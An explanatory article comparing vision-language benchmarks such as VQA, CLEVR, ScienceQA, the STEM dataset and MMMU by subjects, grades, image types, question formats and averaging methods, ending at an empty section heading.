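# What vision-language benchmarks cover: subjects, grade levels, images and question formats

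## The main benchmarks and how they are compared

A vision-language model, which many papers call a multimodal model, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, so that different teams can test their models and compare the results. Each entry in a benchmark, called an item, has an image, a question about the image, the correct answer and, in most benchmarks, a few options to choose from. For example, an item may show a clock and ask for the time, or show a triangle with two sides marked and ask for the length of the third.

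The usual score is accuracy, the share of items that the model answers correctly. Accuracy only makes sense next to the chance level, which is the accuracy that random guessing would reach. If a benchmark has $N$ items and item $i$ offers $k_i$ options, then

$$\text{chance level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k_i}.$$

Random guessing scores about 25% when every question has four options and 50% when every question has two, so a score of 52% is well above chance on a four-option benchmark but may be no better than guessing on a two-option one. Guessing scores close to zero when the model has to write its own answer.

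A benchmark usually has three splits. A model learns from the training split, its builders adjust their settings on the validation split, and they report accuracy on the test split, which must not be used in training. This arrangement suited the period when teams trained a separate model for each benchmark. A model already trained on much of the web needs no training split, but its training data may include the test items.

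### Where the questions came from

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), short for visual question answering, was the first large benchmark of this kind. For each of 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes, three crowd workers each wrote a question. Their instructions described a robot that already understood a lot about images and asked them to "stump this smart robot". Ten other workers then answered each question. The team wanted a broad test of image understanding, with practical uses such as helping visually impaired people. They also added 50,000 clip-art scenes with 150,000 questions, so that researchers could study reasoning without first having to solve the recognition of real objects.

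CLEVR came out of a suspicion about benchmarks like VQA. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, a team from Stanford and Facebook AI Research, thought that models were picking up on biases in the questions instead of looking at the pictures. Their comparison was Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues off the people watching it. So they wrote a program that places three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in a scene, renders the scene with 3D graphics software and generates questions about it. Accuracy on CLEVR, they stressed, was no end in itself, and they wanted researchers to use it together with other datasets. (Most later tables date CLEVR to 2017, the year of its conference publication.)

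At about the same time, Kembhavi, Salvato and colleagues (2016) introduced AI2D, a diagram benchmark named after the Allen Institute for AI, in *A Diagram Is Worth A Dozen Images*. They searched Google Images for the chapter titles of science textbooks for grades 1 to 6, then had crowd workers mark up the results and write multiple-choice questions. *From Terminology to Diagrams* (2026) still cites AI2D, along with ScienceQA, as a benchmark for questions about scientific diagrams.

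The next three benchmarks share a first author, Pan Lu of the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Inter-GPS*, Lu, Gong and colleagues (2021) made Geometry3K from 3,002 problems in two popular high-school textbooks. They needed it to train and test a solver that works through geometry problems theorem by theorem, because the best-known earlier set, GEOS, had only 186 problems. Annotators translated every figure and problem text into a formal language that the solver could read. Each problem has four answer options. Crowd workers answered 56.9% of the problems correctly, and graduates in science or engineering answered 90.9% correctly.

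*IconQA* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) covers much younger pupils, from pre-kindergarten to grade 3. Its mathematics problems come from IXL, a company that sells online practice exercises to schools and families, and it includes only those with coloured icon drawings. It was designed to test reasoning about abstract pictures while requiring as little specialist knowledge as possible.

ScienceQA also comes from IXL. Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Learn to Explain*, wanted to study whether models answer better when they write out an explanation, so they looked for questions that came with one. Of the 21,208 items, 90.5% have an explanation of the answer and 83.9% have a short lecture on the topic. ScienceQA is also a good case for working out a chance level. Two options appear on 52.08% of the items, three on 23.94%, four on 23.07% and five on 0.91%, which gives

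$$\frac{0.5208}{2}+\frac{0.2394}{3}+\frac{0.2307}{4}+\frac{0.0091}{5}\approx 0.400.$$

Random guessing scored 39.83% on the ScienceQA test split. A score of 60% is therefore about 20 points above chance on ScienceQA and 35 points above chance on Geometry3K.

Shen, Yuan and colleagues at Peking University and Washington University in St. Louis made the largest of these sets, the STEM dataset, described in *Measuring Vision-Language STEM Skills of Neural Models* (2024). They thought too many benchmarks compared models with experts, and they wanted to know which school skills a model had mastered and at which grade. The science, engineering and mathematics questions come from IXL, and the much smaller technology part comes from two quiz sites, ProProfs and Triviaplaza.

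IconQA, ScienceQA and the STEM dataset all include exercises from IXL, so good scores on all three are not fully independent evidence of a model's ability. IconQA and the STEM dataset both draw on IXL's mathematics exercises for the youngest grades, and some items may well be in both.

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests models on college-level questions. It describes ScienceQA as the closest existing benchmark but finds that most of its questions are at elementary or middle-school level. About fifty students collected problems for MMMU from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in their own fields. They favoured questions whose answers were in a separate document or at the back of the book, to lower the risk that models had already seen the solutions. Yue, Ni and colleagues then removed the roughly 10% that they judged very easy. MMMU has no training split. It has 150 items that serve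 as worked examples for the model, 900 for validation and 10,500 for testing. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the test, where random guessing scores 23.9%. College seniors working in their own subjects, with textbooks allowed, scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on the validation items.

### The benchmarks side by side

The figures below come from each dataset's own paper, except for one cell.

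| Benchmark | Questions | Images | Subjects | Grades | Image type | Answer format | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA (2015) | 614,163 on photographs; 150,000 on clip-art scenes | 204,721 photographs; 50,000 scenes | None; everyday scenes | None | Photographs; clip art | Free text, or a choice among 18 answers | No list |
| CLEVR (2017) | 999,968, of which 853,554 unique | 100,000 | None | None | Computer-rendered scenes | One word or number | No list; 90 question families |
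| Geometry3K (2021) | 3,002 | 2,342 (from later papers) | Geometry | 6–12 | Geometric figures | Choice among 4 numbers | No list; 4 kinds of goal |
| IconQA (2021) | 107,439 | 96,817 | Mathematics | Pre-K–3 | Icon drawings | Choice among images (57,672) or texts (31,578); fill-in (18,189) | 13 |
| ScienceQA (2022) | 21,208 | 7,803 different images, in 10,332 questions | Natural, social and language science | 1–12 | Diagrams; natural images | Choice among 2–5 options | 379 |
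| STEM dataset (2024) | 1,073,146 | 1,911,728 | Science, technology, engineering, mathematics | Pre-K–8; none for technology | Diagrams; natural images | Choice among texts or images, 2–5 options | 448 |
| MMMU (2023) | 11,550 | No total; 11,264 questions contain an image | 30 college subjects in 6 disciplines | College | 30 types | 94% multiple choice, 6% open | No list; 183 subfields |

The image column counts different things in different rows. ScienceQA's 10,332, which later tables repeat, is the number of questions with an image, and many of those questions share an image. More than half of ScienceQA's questions have no image. The STEM dataset has almost two images per question, presumably because the answer options are often pictures. IconQA has 57,672 questions with pictures as options, so its total of 96,817 images can hardly include those pictures.

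Geometry3K's own table of statistics covers questions, sentences, words and formal statements but not images. The figure of 2,342 images appears in the two later papers led by Pan Lu, who also led the work on Geometry3K. Shen and colleagues give the same figure.

Even a dataset's own paper can contain inconsistent figures. Shen and colleagues say that questions in the STEM dataset have two to four options, but two of the example questions in their appendix, both on genetics, have five. They also report an average of 2,395 questions per skill, which is above the maximum of 2,000 they say they collected for each, so perhaps the cap applied separately to each grade's version of a skill. These slips are minor, but they limit how precisely anyone can compare the datasets.

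The skills column is the least comparable, because IconQA's 13 skills are broad categories such as "counting", while the STEM dataset's 448 are individual exercise types.

### Who draws the published tables

Most readers find these numbers in comparison tables, which nearly always come from papers introducing a new dataset. Researchers have to persuade reviewers that their dataset fills a gap, and they choose the rows and columns with that in mind. Lu and colleagues compare Geometry3K with four older geometry datasets, and it leads in every column, with the most problems, words and kinds of shape, the widest range of grades, and the only problems that require sines and cosines. Yue and colleagues likewise compare MMMU with earlier benchmarks on breadth and depth, and MMMU leads on both.

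The habit is easiest to see in the papers on IconQA, ScienceQA and the STEM dataset, because their tables share many rows, including those for Geometry3K and IconQA. The tables differ in their columns.

Lu and colleagues' IconQA paper compares benchmarks in a table with columns for visual answers, commonsense and arithmetic. IconQA has a tick for all three. VQA and AI2D have one for commonsense only, Geometry3K has one for arithmetic only, and CLEVR has none. The table has no column for school grade, which would have made IconQA look narrow.

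One year later, in the ScienceQA paper, Lu and colleagues replace those three columns with columns for grades, science subjects, lectures and explanations. IconQA, which had no gaps in the previous year's table, is now marked as lacking both lectures and explanations. Only ScienceQA is marked as having both.

Shen and colleagues drop the columns for lectures and explanations and add columns for skills, difficulty and whether every question has an image. In this table, ScienceQA gets a cross because some of its questions have no image, and the STEM dataset has the most questions, images and skills.

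Highlighting what a new dataset adds isn't dishonest, since it should have something the older ones lack. But a blank cell beside an older benchmark in a comparison table mostly reflects the choice of features to compare.

Some of the papers' claims to have the largest dataset or the longest questions conflict with their own tables. In the ScienceQA paper, Lu and colleagues write that their dataset has the largest set of images, but their table lists 10,332 images for ScienceQA and 96,817 for IconQA. In the IconQA paper, they claim the longest questions of all the datasets compared. IconQA does have the longest single question, at 73 words, but its average of 8.4 words ranks sixth out of eight. Shen and colleagues call the STEM dataset the largest among existing datasets, but DVQA, a set of 2,325,316 generated questions about bar charts, is more than twice its size. DVQA appears in the IconQA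 paper's table but not in theirs.

The comparison of skill counts also depends on which subjects are included. The STEM paper's main table lists 448 skills for the STEM dataset and 379 for ScienceQA. The STEM dataset has more because it includes 351 mathematics skills. In science, the appendix lists 167 skills for ScienceQA and 82 for the STEM dataset.

Some labels are misleading even when the numbers are right. The IconQA and STEM tables both list CLEVR's image type as "natural", but every CLEVR scene is a computer rendering of plain solids, and Lu and colleagues call the dataset synthetic a few pages earlier. A reader who trusts the label would conclude that a model with a high CLEVR score can cope with photographs, which CLEVR does not test.

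The STEM table also lists ScienceQA's subject as "science", but the dataset includes social science and language science, with questions about state capitals and the order of words in a dictionary. A model can therefore gain points on it without knowing any physics or biology. The same column lists MMLU, a text-only benchmark of 57 tasks, as "STEM", although Shen and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that STEM is only part of MMLU.

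The wrong or doubtful counts are harder to spot because they are repeated from table to table. The IconQA and ScienceQA tables both list 4,563 questions for AI2D, but the original paper, by Kembhavi and colleagues, reports more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions on more than 5,000 diagrams. The later tables' image count of 4,903 seems reliable, since *AI2D-RST* (2019), which describes a further annotation of 1,000 of the diagrams, gives the same number for the released dataset. But 4,563 questions on 4,903 diagrams would leave some diagrams with no question, whereas the original paper has about three per diagram. The smaller number may refer to a subset, or to questions with different wording. Until someone traces its source, the original figure is better to cite.

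Geometry3K has a similar problem within a single paper. Lu and colleagues give it 36,736 words in the table comparing it with other datasets, but 30,146 in the table of its own statistics directly below.

Surveys also make mistakes, even though they have no dataset to promote. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) credits CLEVR with "millions" of question-answer pairs, when it has just under one million. *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) correctly lists CLEVR under synthetic images but gives it 864,968 questions instead of 999,968, probably because a digit was dropped from the size of the test split. Johnson and colleagues report 699,989 training questions, 149,991 validation questions and 149,988 test questions, and changing the last figure to 14,988 gives a total of exactly 864,968.

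## Subject coverage

A subject is the field of knowledge that an item belongs to, such as geometry, biology or history. Most papers list their subjects, but a list doesn't show how much each subject counts towards the score. For example, the benchmark EXAMS-V has exam questions from 20 fields in eleven languages. *VLM@school* (Peinl and Tischler, 2025) reports that 185 of the 258 German test questions in EXAMS-V are about physics and only 5 are about geography. A model's German score on EXAMS-V therefore depends mostly on its physics answers.

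Suppose a benchmark has $S$ subjects and a model's accuracy on subject $s$ is $a_s$. Its overall score is a weighted average,

$$A=\sum_{s=1}^{S} w_s\,a_s,$$

where the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. In a micro-average every question counts equally, so $w_s=n_s/N$, the subject's share of all $N$ questions. In a macro-average every subject counts equally, so $w_s=1/S$. The two averages are close when the subjects are about the same size, but they can be far apart when one subject has many more questions than another.

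### Benchmarks with one subject or none

VQA and CLEVR don't cover any school subject, and most of their questions require no classroom knowledge beyond counting and the names of shapes.

Skill at school subjects seems to have little to do with performance on VQA, at least in one small test by Shen and colleagues. They trained a separate copy of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image, on each of the four subjects in the STEM dataset, then tested the copies on VQA. The original model scored 24.7%, and the copies scored between 24.8% and 27.3%, an average gain of 1.2 points. These scores are all low, so this is weak evidence.

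Geometry3K and IconQA each cover a single subject, which Shen and colleagues list as "Math" for both, but they test quite different knowledge. A Geometry3K problem may need the sine of an angle, while an IconQA question may ask a child to count objects or match a clock to a time. Subject labels also vary between papers. In the ScienceQA paper, Lu and colleagues file Geometry3K under natural science and IconQA under mathematics.

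### ScienceQA's subject tree

Lu and colleagues classify each ScienceQA item by subject, topic, category and skill. There are three subjects (natural science, social science and language science), 26 topics, 127 categories and 379 skills, where a skill is roughly one type of exercise. For example, one item describes a boy choosing between blueberry and cranberry muffins and asks which result would be a cost. Its subject is social science, its topic is economics, its category is basic economic principles and its skill is "costs and benefits". An item that asks which of two sentences contains a metaphor belongs to language science, under figurative language.

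Lu and colleagues don't print the number of questions in each subject, but their results are enough to work it out. They report each model's accuracy on the three subjects and on the whole test split. Let $n$, $s$ and $l$ be the shares of natural, social and language science. Two of the models they trained, VisualBERT and Patch-TRM, give

$$59.33\,n+69.18\,s+61.18\,l=61.87,$$
$$65.19\,n+46.79\,s+65.55\,l=61.42,$$
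$$n+s+l=1.$$

An estimated 53% of ScienceQA's questions are about natural science, 21% about social science and 26% about language science. As a check, weighting the three subject scores of GPT-3, OpenAI's text model from 2020, by these shares gives an overall score of 74.02%, close to the reported 74.04%. Nearly half of a ScienceQA score therefore comes from questions outside natural science.

VisualBERT scored slightly higher overall than Patch-TRM because it led by 22 points in social science, but Patch-TRM was better by almost 6 points in natural science and by more than 4 in language science. Someone choosing between them for physics and biology questions by overall score alone would have picked the wrong model.

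The score from random guessing also differs between subjects, because their questions have different numbers of answer options. It was 40.28% in natural science, 46.13% in social science and 29.25% in language science. GPT-3 scored 66.59% in social science and 78.00% in language science, a difference of about 11 points, but its margin over random guessing was about 20 points in social science and 49 in language science.

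The 21,208 items contain only 9,122 different questions, so each wording appears 2.3 times on average. Items with the same wording may still have different answers, because a question such as "Which sentence uses a metaphor?" can go with any pair of sentences. The lectures repeat far more often, since 17,798 items share just 261 lectures, or about 68 items per lecture.

### Mathematics in the STEM dataset

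The STEM dataset covers four subjects, but 351 of its 448 skills are in mathematics, compared with 82 in science, 9 in technology and 6 in engineering. Mathematics also makes up 80% of the questions. Shen and colleagues reported a macro-average to offset this imbalance.

Two of the models they tested show how much depends on that choice. CLIP RN50x64 was the best of the nine CLIP versions they compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is an OpenAI text model that received captions instead of images. Both are long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any pair of models.

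| Subject | Test questions | Share | Random guessing | CLIP RN50x64 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 37,277 | 17.4% | 38.6% | 50.9% | 50.1% |
| Technology | 1,713 | 0.8% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 26.3% |
| Engineering | 3,486 | 1.6% | 44.9% | 55.5% | 74.6% |
| Mathematics | 171,601 | 80.2% | 39.1% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| Macro-average | | | 36.9% | 54.9% | 49.0% |
| Micro-average | 214,077 | 100% | 39.0% | 45.0% | 46.2% |

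With equal weight for each subject, CLIP wins by 5.9 points. With equal weight for each question, its score is

$$\frac{37{,}277\times 50.9+1{,}713\times 70.0+3{,}486\times 55.5+171{,}601\times 43.2}{214{,}077}\approx 45.0,$$

and the same sum for GPT-3.5-Turbo gives 46.2. The order reverses, and neither model has answered a single question differently.

CLIP leads the macro-average only because of technology. Without that subject, GPT-3.5-Turbo would lead by 56.6% to 49.9%. One technology question counts about as much as 100 mathematics questions in the macro-average. The 1,713 technology questions are enough to measure accuracy to within about two points, but they cover only nine skills, such as recognising the parts of a computer, and those skills make up a quarter of the macro-average.

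The engineering label can also be misleading, because its six skills include telling control groups from experimental groups and finding the independent variable in an experiment, which most schools teach as part of science.

The choice of average also affects the comparison with people. Shen and colleagues gave seven university students 80 questions, 20 from each subject. The students averaged 83.0%, with 92.1% in mathematics but only 62.9% in technology. Weighting each subject by its number of test questions would raise their average to 91.5% and widen the gap between the students and CLIP from 28 points to 47.

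Shen and colleagues report separate scores for each subject in the STEM dataset, and these are more useful than either a micro-average or a macro-average. A micro-average estimates how a model would do on a question picked at random from the dataset, which is usually a mathematics question. A macro-average treats four very unequal collections as equally good samples of their fields.

### The dependence on IXL

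IconQA and all of ScienceQA come from IXL, an American company that makes school exercises. IXL also supplied more than 99% of the STEM dataset, everything except its 8,566 technology questions.

ScienceQA and the STEM dataset overlap in at least some of their material. Lu and colleagues print a ScienceQA item about a stork's neck whose skill is "Animal adaptations: beaks, mouths, and necks". The STEM dataset includes the same skill for grade 5. Even if no item is in both datasets, a model that has learned this type of exercise from one has an advantage on the other.

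ScienceQA and the STEM dataset differ in subject coverage because the two teams chose different exercises to download. Lu and colleagues took science, social science and language exercises for ScienceQA, while Shen and colleagues took science, engineering and mathematics exercises for the STEM dataset. Shen and colleagues capped the number of problems per skill, so subjects with more exercise types in IXL's catalogue ended up with more questions. Mathematics has 78% of the skills and 80% of the questions. Its share therefore mostly reflects how many types of mathematics exercise IXL has written, and is a poor measure of how important mathematics is within science and technology.

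Both datasets also follow American school curricula. Both teams say that their questions align with California's school standards, and many of ScienceQA's social science questions are about American states and their capitals. A model that scores high on these datasets may therefore not do as well on another country's curriculum.

Shen and colleagues also took their main human baseline from IXL. They wrote that models performed 54.7% below average elementary students, but they did not test any elementary students. They scored the models with IXL's own system and compared the average over grades 1 to 6, which was 40.8, with 90, the score that IXL treats as excellent. The average pupil may well score below 90, which is a target for a pupil who has mastered a skill.

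### College subjects in MMMU

MMMU covers 30 college subjects in six disciplines. Yue and colleagues started from the common university majors and kept those in which images regularly carry useful information. They left out law and linguistics because they couldn't find enough questions with images.

The Chinese benchmark *CMMMU* (2024) covers the same six disciplines, and each discipline's share differs by at most 1.2 percentage points.

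| Discipline | MMMU test questions | CMMMU test questions | GPT-4V on MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and engineering | 2,784 (26.5%) | 2,974 (27.0%) | 41.7% |
| Science | 2,426 (23.1%) | 2,494 (22.7%) | 48.4% |
| Health and medicine | 1,752 (16.7%) | 1,865 (17.0%) | 63.5% |
| Business | 1,428 (13.6%) | 1,538 (14.0%) | 64.3% |
| Art and design | 1,163 (11.1%) | 1,091 (9.9%) | 65.3% |
| Humanities and social science | 947 (9.0%) | 1,038 (9.4%) | 76.3% |

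Half of the questions in each benchmark are in science, technology and engineering, while the humanities and social sciences together make up less than a tenth. In MMMU, the disciplines with the most questions were also the hardest for GPT-4V. It scored 55.7% on the micro-average that Yue and colleagues report, and would have scored 59.9% on a macro-average over the six disciplines. The difference is smaller than in the STEM dataset because MMMU's largest discipline is only about three times the size of its smallest.

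Yue and colleagues suggest that models did better in the humanities and art because the images there look more like ordinary photographs and the questions need less reasoning. That seems plausible, though not every such question is easy. For example, GPT-4V relied on what it had learned from text about imperialism and misread a political cartoon that showed the United States as a saviour.

MMMU's validation split has 30 questions for each of its 30 subjects, while the test split has more questions in some subjects than in others. Some models scored noticeably higher on validation. LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open model, scored 51.1% on validation and 44.7% on test. The different mix of subjects may explain part of this gap, but the model's developers may also have tuned it to do well on the validation questions. The college seniors answered only validation questions, so their scores should be compared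 with models' validation scores.

### Chinese school exams

Three more recent benchmarks draw on Chinese school materials, and none of them includes history, literature or social studies.

The largest benchmark is MDK12-Bench (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It has 141,320 exam questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, geography and information science, and 55.1% of them have no image. The team collected 5.8 million questions from open repositories, filtered them with rules, GPT-4o and help from teachers, and translated the Chinese ones into English.

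They also labelled the questions with 6,225 knowledge points, which are specific things a pupil should know. In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) report that the most frequent tenth of these points account for about 70–80% of the questions. They kept this imbalance on purpose because real exams also test the basics repeatedly, but it means that a model could fail most of the knowledge points and still get a good score.

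Accuracy also varied by subject. Averaged over the models, accuracy in mathematics and physics was 7.6 points below the overall average of 59.8%, and accuracy in the other four subjects was 3.7 points above it. The same models would have scored higher on a benchmark with more biology and less physics.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), a team from the Chinese company Baichuan and Peking University, used quotas to balance the subjects in *K12Vista*. They started with about 300,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and geography. They removed faulty questions, questions that three small models could answer, and questions that a large model could answer without the image. Then they sampled at least 1,000 questions for every combination of subject, grade and question format.

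That rule would require 180,000 questions if K12Vista counted twelve separate grades, but K12Vista has 33,660. The total fits if "grade" means primary, middle or high school and only one subject, almost certainly mathematics, has primary-school questions. Mathematics would then have nine combinations and the other four subjects six each, making 33 combinations of about 1,000 questions each.

GPT-4o's published scores support this. It scored 45.56% on primary, 37.42% on middle-school and 30.39% on high-school questions. Weighting these scores by 3, 15 and 15 gives 34.96%, close to the reported overall score of 35.02%. If these weights are right, mathematics has about 27% of the questions and each of the other subjects about 18%.

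This split is much more even than the STEM dataset's, which makes the subject scores easier to compare. It doesn't show what Chinese exams contain, though. Before applying the quotas, Li and colleagues dropped the questions that models answered easily, so an easy subject may have lost many of its ordinary questions and kept its unusual ones.

Li and colleagues took K12Vista's questions mainly from non-public school exams rather than from IXL. They had the providers' permission and chose these exams so that models would be less likely to have seen the questions in training. K12Vista should therefore be more independent of the IXL benchmarks than they are of each other.

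CSVQA is the narrowest of the three. Its 1,378 questions come from Chinese high-school textbooks and exam papers and cover only biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Jian, Qiu and colleagues (2025) count this "pure STEM focus" as an advantage over ScienceQA and MMMU. Solving for the subject weights, as for ScienceQA, gives about 31% for physics and between 21% and 25% for each of the others.

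Even within this narrow range, the gap between two models' scores depends on the mix of subjects. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 49.6% overall, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 38.5%. They were almost level in biology, at 46.2% and 45.7%, but o1 led by 59.0% to 37.5% in mathematics.

### The humanities

How much these benchmarks cover the humanities depends on what their creators wanted to measure and which questions came with pictures. Jian and colleagues excluded the humanities by design, as did Shen and colleagues. In MDK12-Bench and K12Vista, the closest subject to the humanities is geography. About a fifth of ScienceQA is social science, but much of that is factual knowledge for younger pupils, such as state capitals. MMMU includes a small share of college-level humanities questions.

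VLM@school, by Peinl and Tischler of Hof University of Applied Sciences in Germany, has a much larger share. It has 2,038 questions about 486 images, aimed at German pupils in grades 8 to 10. The questions cover nine subjects, listed here with the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the strongest overall of the 13 open models in the test:

| Subject | Questions | Images | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
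| Mathematics | 308 | 112 | 34.09% |
| Arts | 286 | 57 | 41.96% |
| History | 264 | 52 | 54.36% |
| Geography | 251 | 46 | 41.04% |
| Physics | 234 | 52 | 47.65% |
| Religion | 206 | 65 | 47.33% |
| Biology | 169 | 33 | 48.53% |
| Music | 166 | 34 | 31.03% |
| Sports | 154 | 35 | 43.84% |

History and religion make up 23% of the questions, arts and music make up 22%, and mathematics, physics and biology make up 35%. The history questions include reading a map of the lands Charles V inherited, and the religion questions include naming the scene in a painting. The music questions involve reading notation, for example to find a note that several chords share.

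Model scores vary widely across humanities subjects. Across 13 models, the best scores in history and religion were both around 54%, the highest of any subject, which fits GPT-4V's strong humanities result on MMMU. The best score in music was about 31%, below even mathematics. A category like MMMU's "art and design", or a single humanities score, can hide differences of this size.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 43.26% overall on VLM@school, compared with 70.0% on MMMU. Little of that gap can be attributed to subjects, because VLM@school also differs in language and format. Its questions are in German, the model has to write its own answer, and some questions are deliberately unanswerable from the image. InternVL3-78B scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL-32B on MMMU, at 72.2%, but lower on VLM@school, at 38.15%.

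VLM@school is small. Its 264 history questions use only 52 images, so a model that misreads one map may lose several points. Peinl and Tischler wrote most of the questions and added hints to some, especially in religion, because a question such as "Who is standing on the left?" could otherwise have more than one answer. The scores are reasonable evidence of how models handle these images, but 52 images are a small sample of what pupils learn in history.

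## What counts as a skill

A skill is something the solver has to do to answer a question, and two questions on the same subject can need different skills. Suppose a test contains two geometry questions. The first gives two angles of a triangle, 50° and 60°, and asks for the third. The second shows a drawing of the same triangle, with the two numbers next to their corners and an $x$ next to the third corner, and asks for $x$. The answer to both is 180° − 50° − 60° = 70°. The first question needs only a formula. For the second, the solver also has to find the numbers in the drawing and match each one to its corner. A model that gets only the first question right probably knows the geometry and misreads the figure, but a geometry score of 50% isn't enough to tell that.

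Most benchmarks attach skill labels to questions that already exist. CLEVR instead builds each question from the operations needed to answer it.

### How CLEVR builds a question

Johnson and colleagues start with a description of a scene, before there is any picture or question. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, rubber or metal, and has one of eight colours, which allows 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object. The description, called a scene graph, lists every object's attributes and position and records which objects are left of, right of, in front of or behind which others. One object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground. Graphics software then renders the picture from the scene graph.

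The second part is a functional program, a chain of elementary operations that runs on the scene graph and returns an answer. There are about 25 operations. For example, `filter_color` keeps the objects of one colour, `relate` finds the objects on a given side of another object, `count` counts a set and `query_size` returns an object's size. Others compare two numbers or two attributes.

The third ingredient is a question family, which pairs a program template with several wordings. One family has the wording "How many [colour] [material] things are there?" Choosing red and leaving the material blank gives "How many red things are there?" and the program `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`. CLEVR has 90 families, with about four wordings each. The team wrote one or two wordings per family, and crowd workers rephrased them.

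To make a question, the generator picks a family, fills in the blanks, runs the program to get the answer and words the question in one of the family's phrasings. It rejects questions that are ambiguous or include irrelevant details for the scene. For example, "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no single answer if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, and the sphere is irrelevant if the scene has only one cube. The generator also discards some questions so that the answers within each family are about equally common.

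Johnson and colleagues work through the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a scene with a large brown cube at the back, a grey cylinder in the middle and a small brown cube in front:

1. `scene` returns all three objects.
2. `filter_shape` keeps the cylinder.
3. `unique` confirms that there is only one cylinder.
4. `relate` returns everything behind it, which is the large cube.
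5. `filter_shape` keeps the cubes in that set, so nothing changes.
6. `unique` confirms that there is only one cube left.
7. `query_color` returns "brown".

This program lists more skills than the question needs. Both cubes are brown, so a model that ignores the cylinder and names the colour of either cube still gets the right answer. Johnson and colleagues call the shortest program that gives the right answer the effective question. Here it is "What color is the cube?", which takes four operations instead of seven. Among questions that ask for an attribute, the early models' accuracy fell as the effective question got longer, but had no clear relation to the length of the full program.

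Some questions about position also have a shortcut. One asks what material the purple cube in front of the yellow metal sphere is made of. The front half of the picture has only one purple cube, so a solver can find it without looking for the sphere. The best early model did much worse on attribute questions once the team removed cases like this. A program therefore lists skills that would be enough to answer a question, but a model may need fewer.

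### CLEVR scores since 2016

CLEVR's questions fall into five broad types according to the last operation in each question's program. For a human baseline, Johnson and colleagues took the majority answer of three crowd workers on each of 5,500 test questions. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) reports these scores alongside its own and those of the early models. The last row comes from *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which used the validation split. All figures are percentages.

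| System | Read an attribute | Compare attributes | Does it exist? | Count | Compare two counts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.0 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 92.6 |
| Most common answer for the question type | 36.0 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 34.6 | 51.0 | 41.8 |
| Question text only | 36.8 | 51.8 | 61.1 | 41.7 | 69.8 | 46.8 |
| Question and image summary | 49.3 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 43.7 | 67.1 | 52.3 |
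| Stacked attention | 82.6 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 64.4 | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| FiLM (2017) | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 94.3 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| NS-VQA (2018) | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

A low score on one type of question can be due at least partly to training, as it was for stacked attention, a design that processes an image twice and gives more weight each time to the regions that seem relevant. Johnson and colleagues found that every model they tested scored about 50% on yes-or-no questions about whether two objects share an attribute, and they suggested that stacked attention could not attend to two objects at once. Later implementations of the same design contradicted this, scoring 70.8% on these questions in the table by Yi and colleagues and 75.4% in the one by Perez and colleagues.

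In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues showed that models can tie a skill, such as naming colours, to particular objects. They trained models on scenes in which cubes had four of the colours and cylinders had the other four, then tested them on scenes with the colours swapped. Stacked attention's accuracy at naming the colours of cubes and cylinders dropped from 85% to 51%.

FiLM passed the human score on CLEVR within a year of the benchmark's release. One part of the system uses the question to produce two numbers for each of the image network's feature maps. The system multiplies the map by the first number and adds the second, so the question changes which features of the picture matter. NS-VQA, by Yi and colleagues, reverses the process that generated CLEVR. One network turns the picture back into a list of objects, another turns the question back into a program, and ordinary Python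 code runs the program on the list, with one function for each CLEVR operation.

Yi and colleagues needed only 4,000 images to train the picture network. They first trained the question network on 270 example programs, three from each family, and then on questions and answers alone. When they started with one program per family instead of three, accuracy was 74.4%. Johnson and colleagues had warned that a system with built-in knowledge of CLEVR's world might do well on it and fail elsewhere, and NS-VQA resembles such a system. Its 99.8% accuracy is good evidence that it can recover CLEVR's scenes and programs, but weak evidence that it can count or compare objects in photographs.

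Nearly all systems trained on CLEVR now answer nearly every question correctly, so the scores are no longer useful for comparing them. *NeSyCoCo* (2024) reports 99.7% for both its own system and one from 2021.

General vision-language models without special training on CLEVR found this kind of question much harder, at least until 2025. *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025) cites studies in which such models struggled even to count to ten. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced ruCLEVR, a Russian counterpart with 1,148 questions. Some of its scenes are new, and others are recoloured CLEVR scenes. People scored 96%. The best model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, scored 63% when a trained judge model accepted any answer with the right meaning, and 50% when the wording had to match. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 53% and 31%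 on the same measures. The team machine-translated the questions from English, so part of the gap between people and models may come from language. These models are also old by now, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

### IconQA's 13 categories

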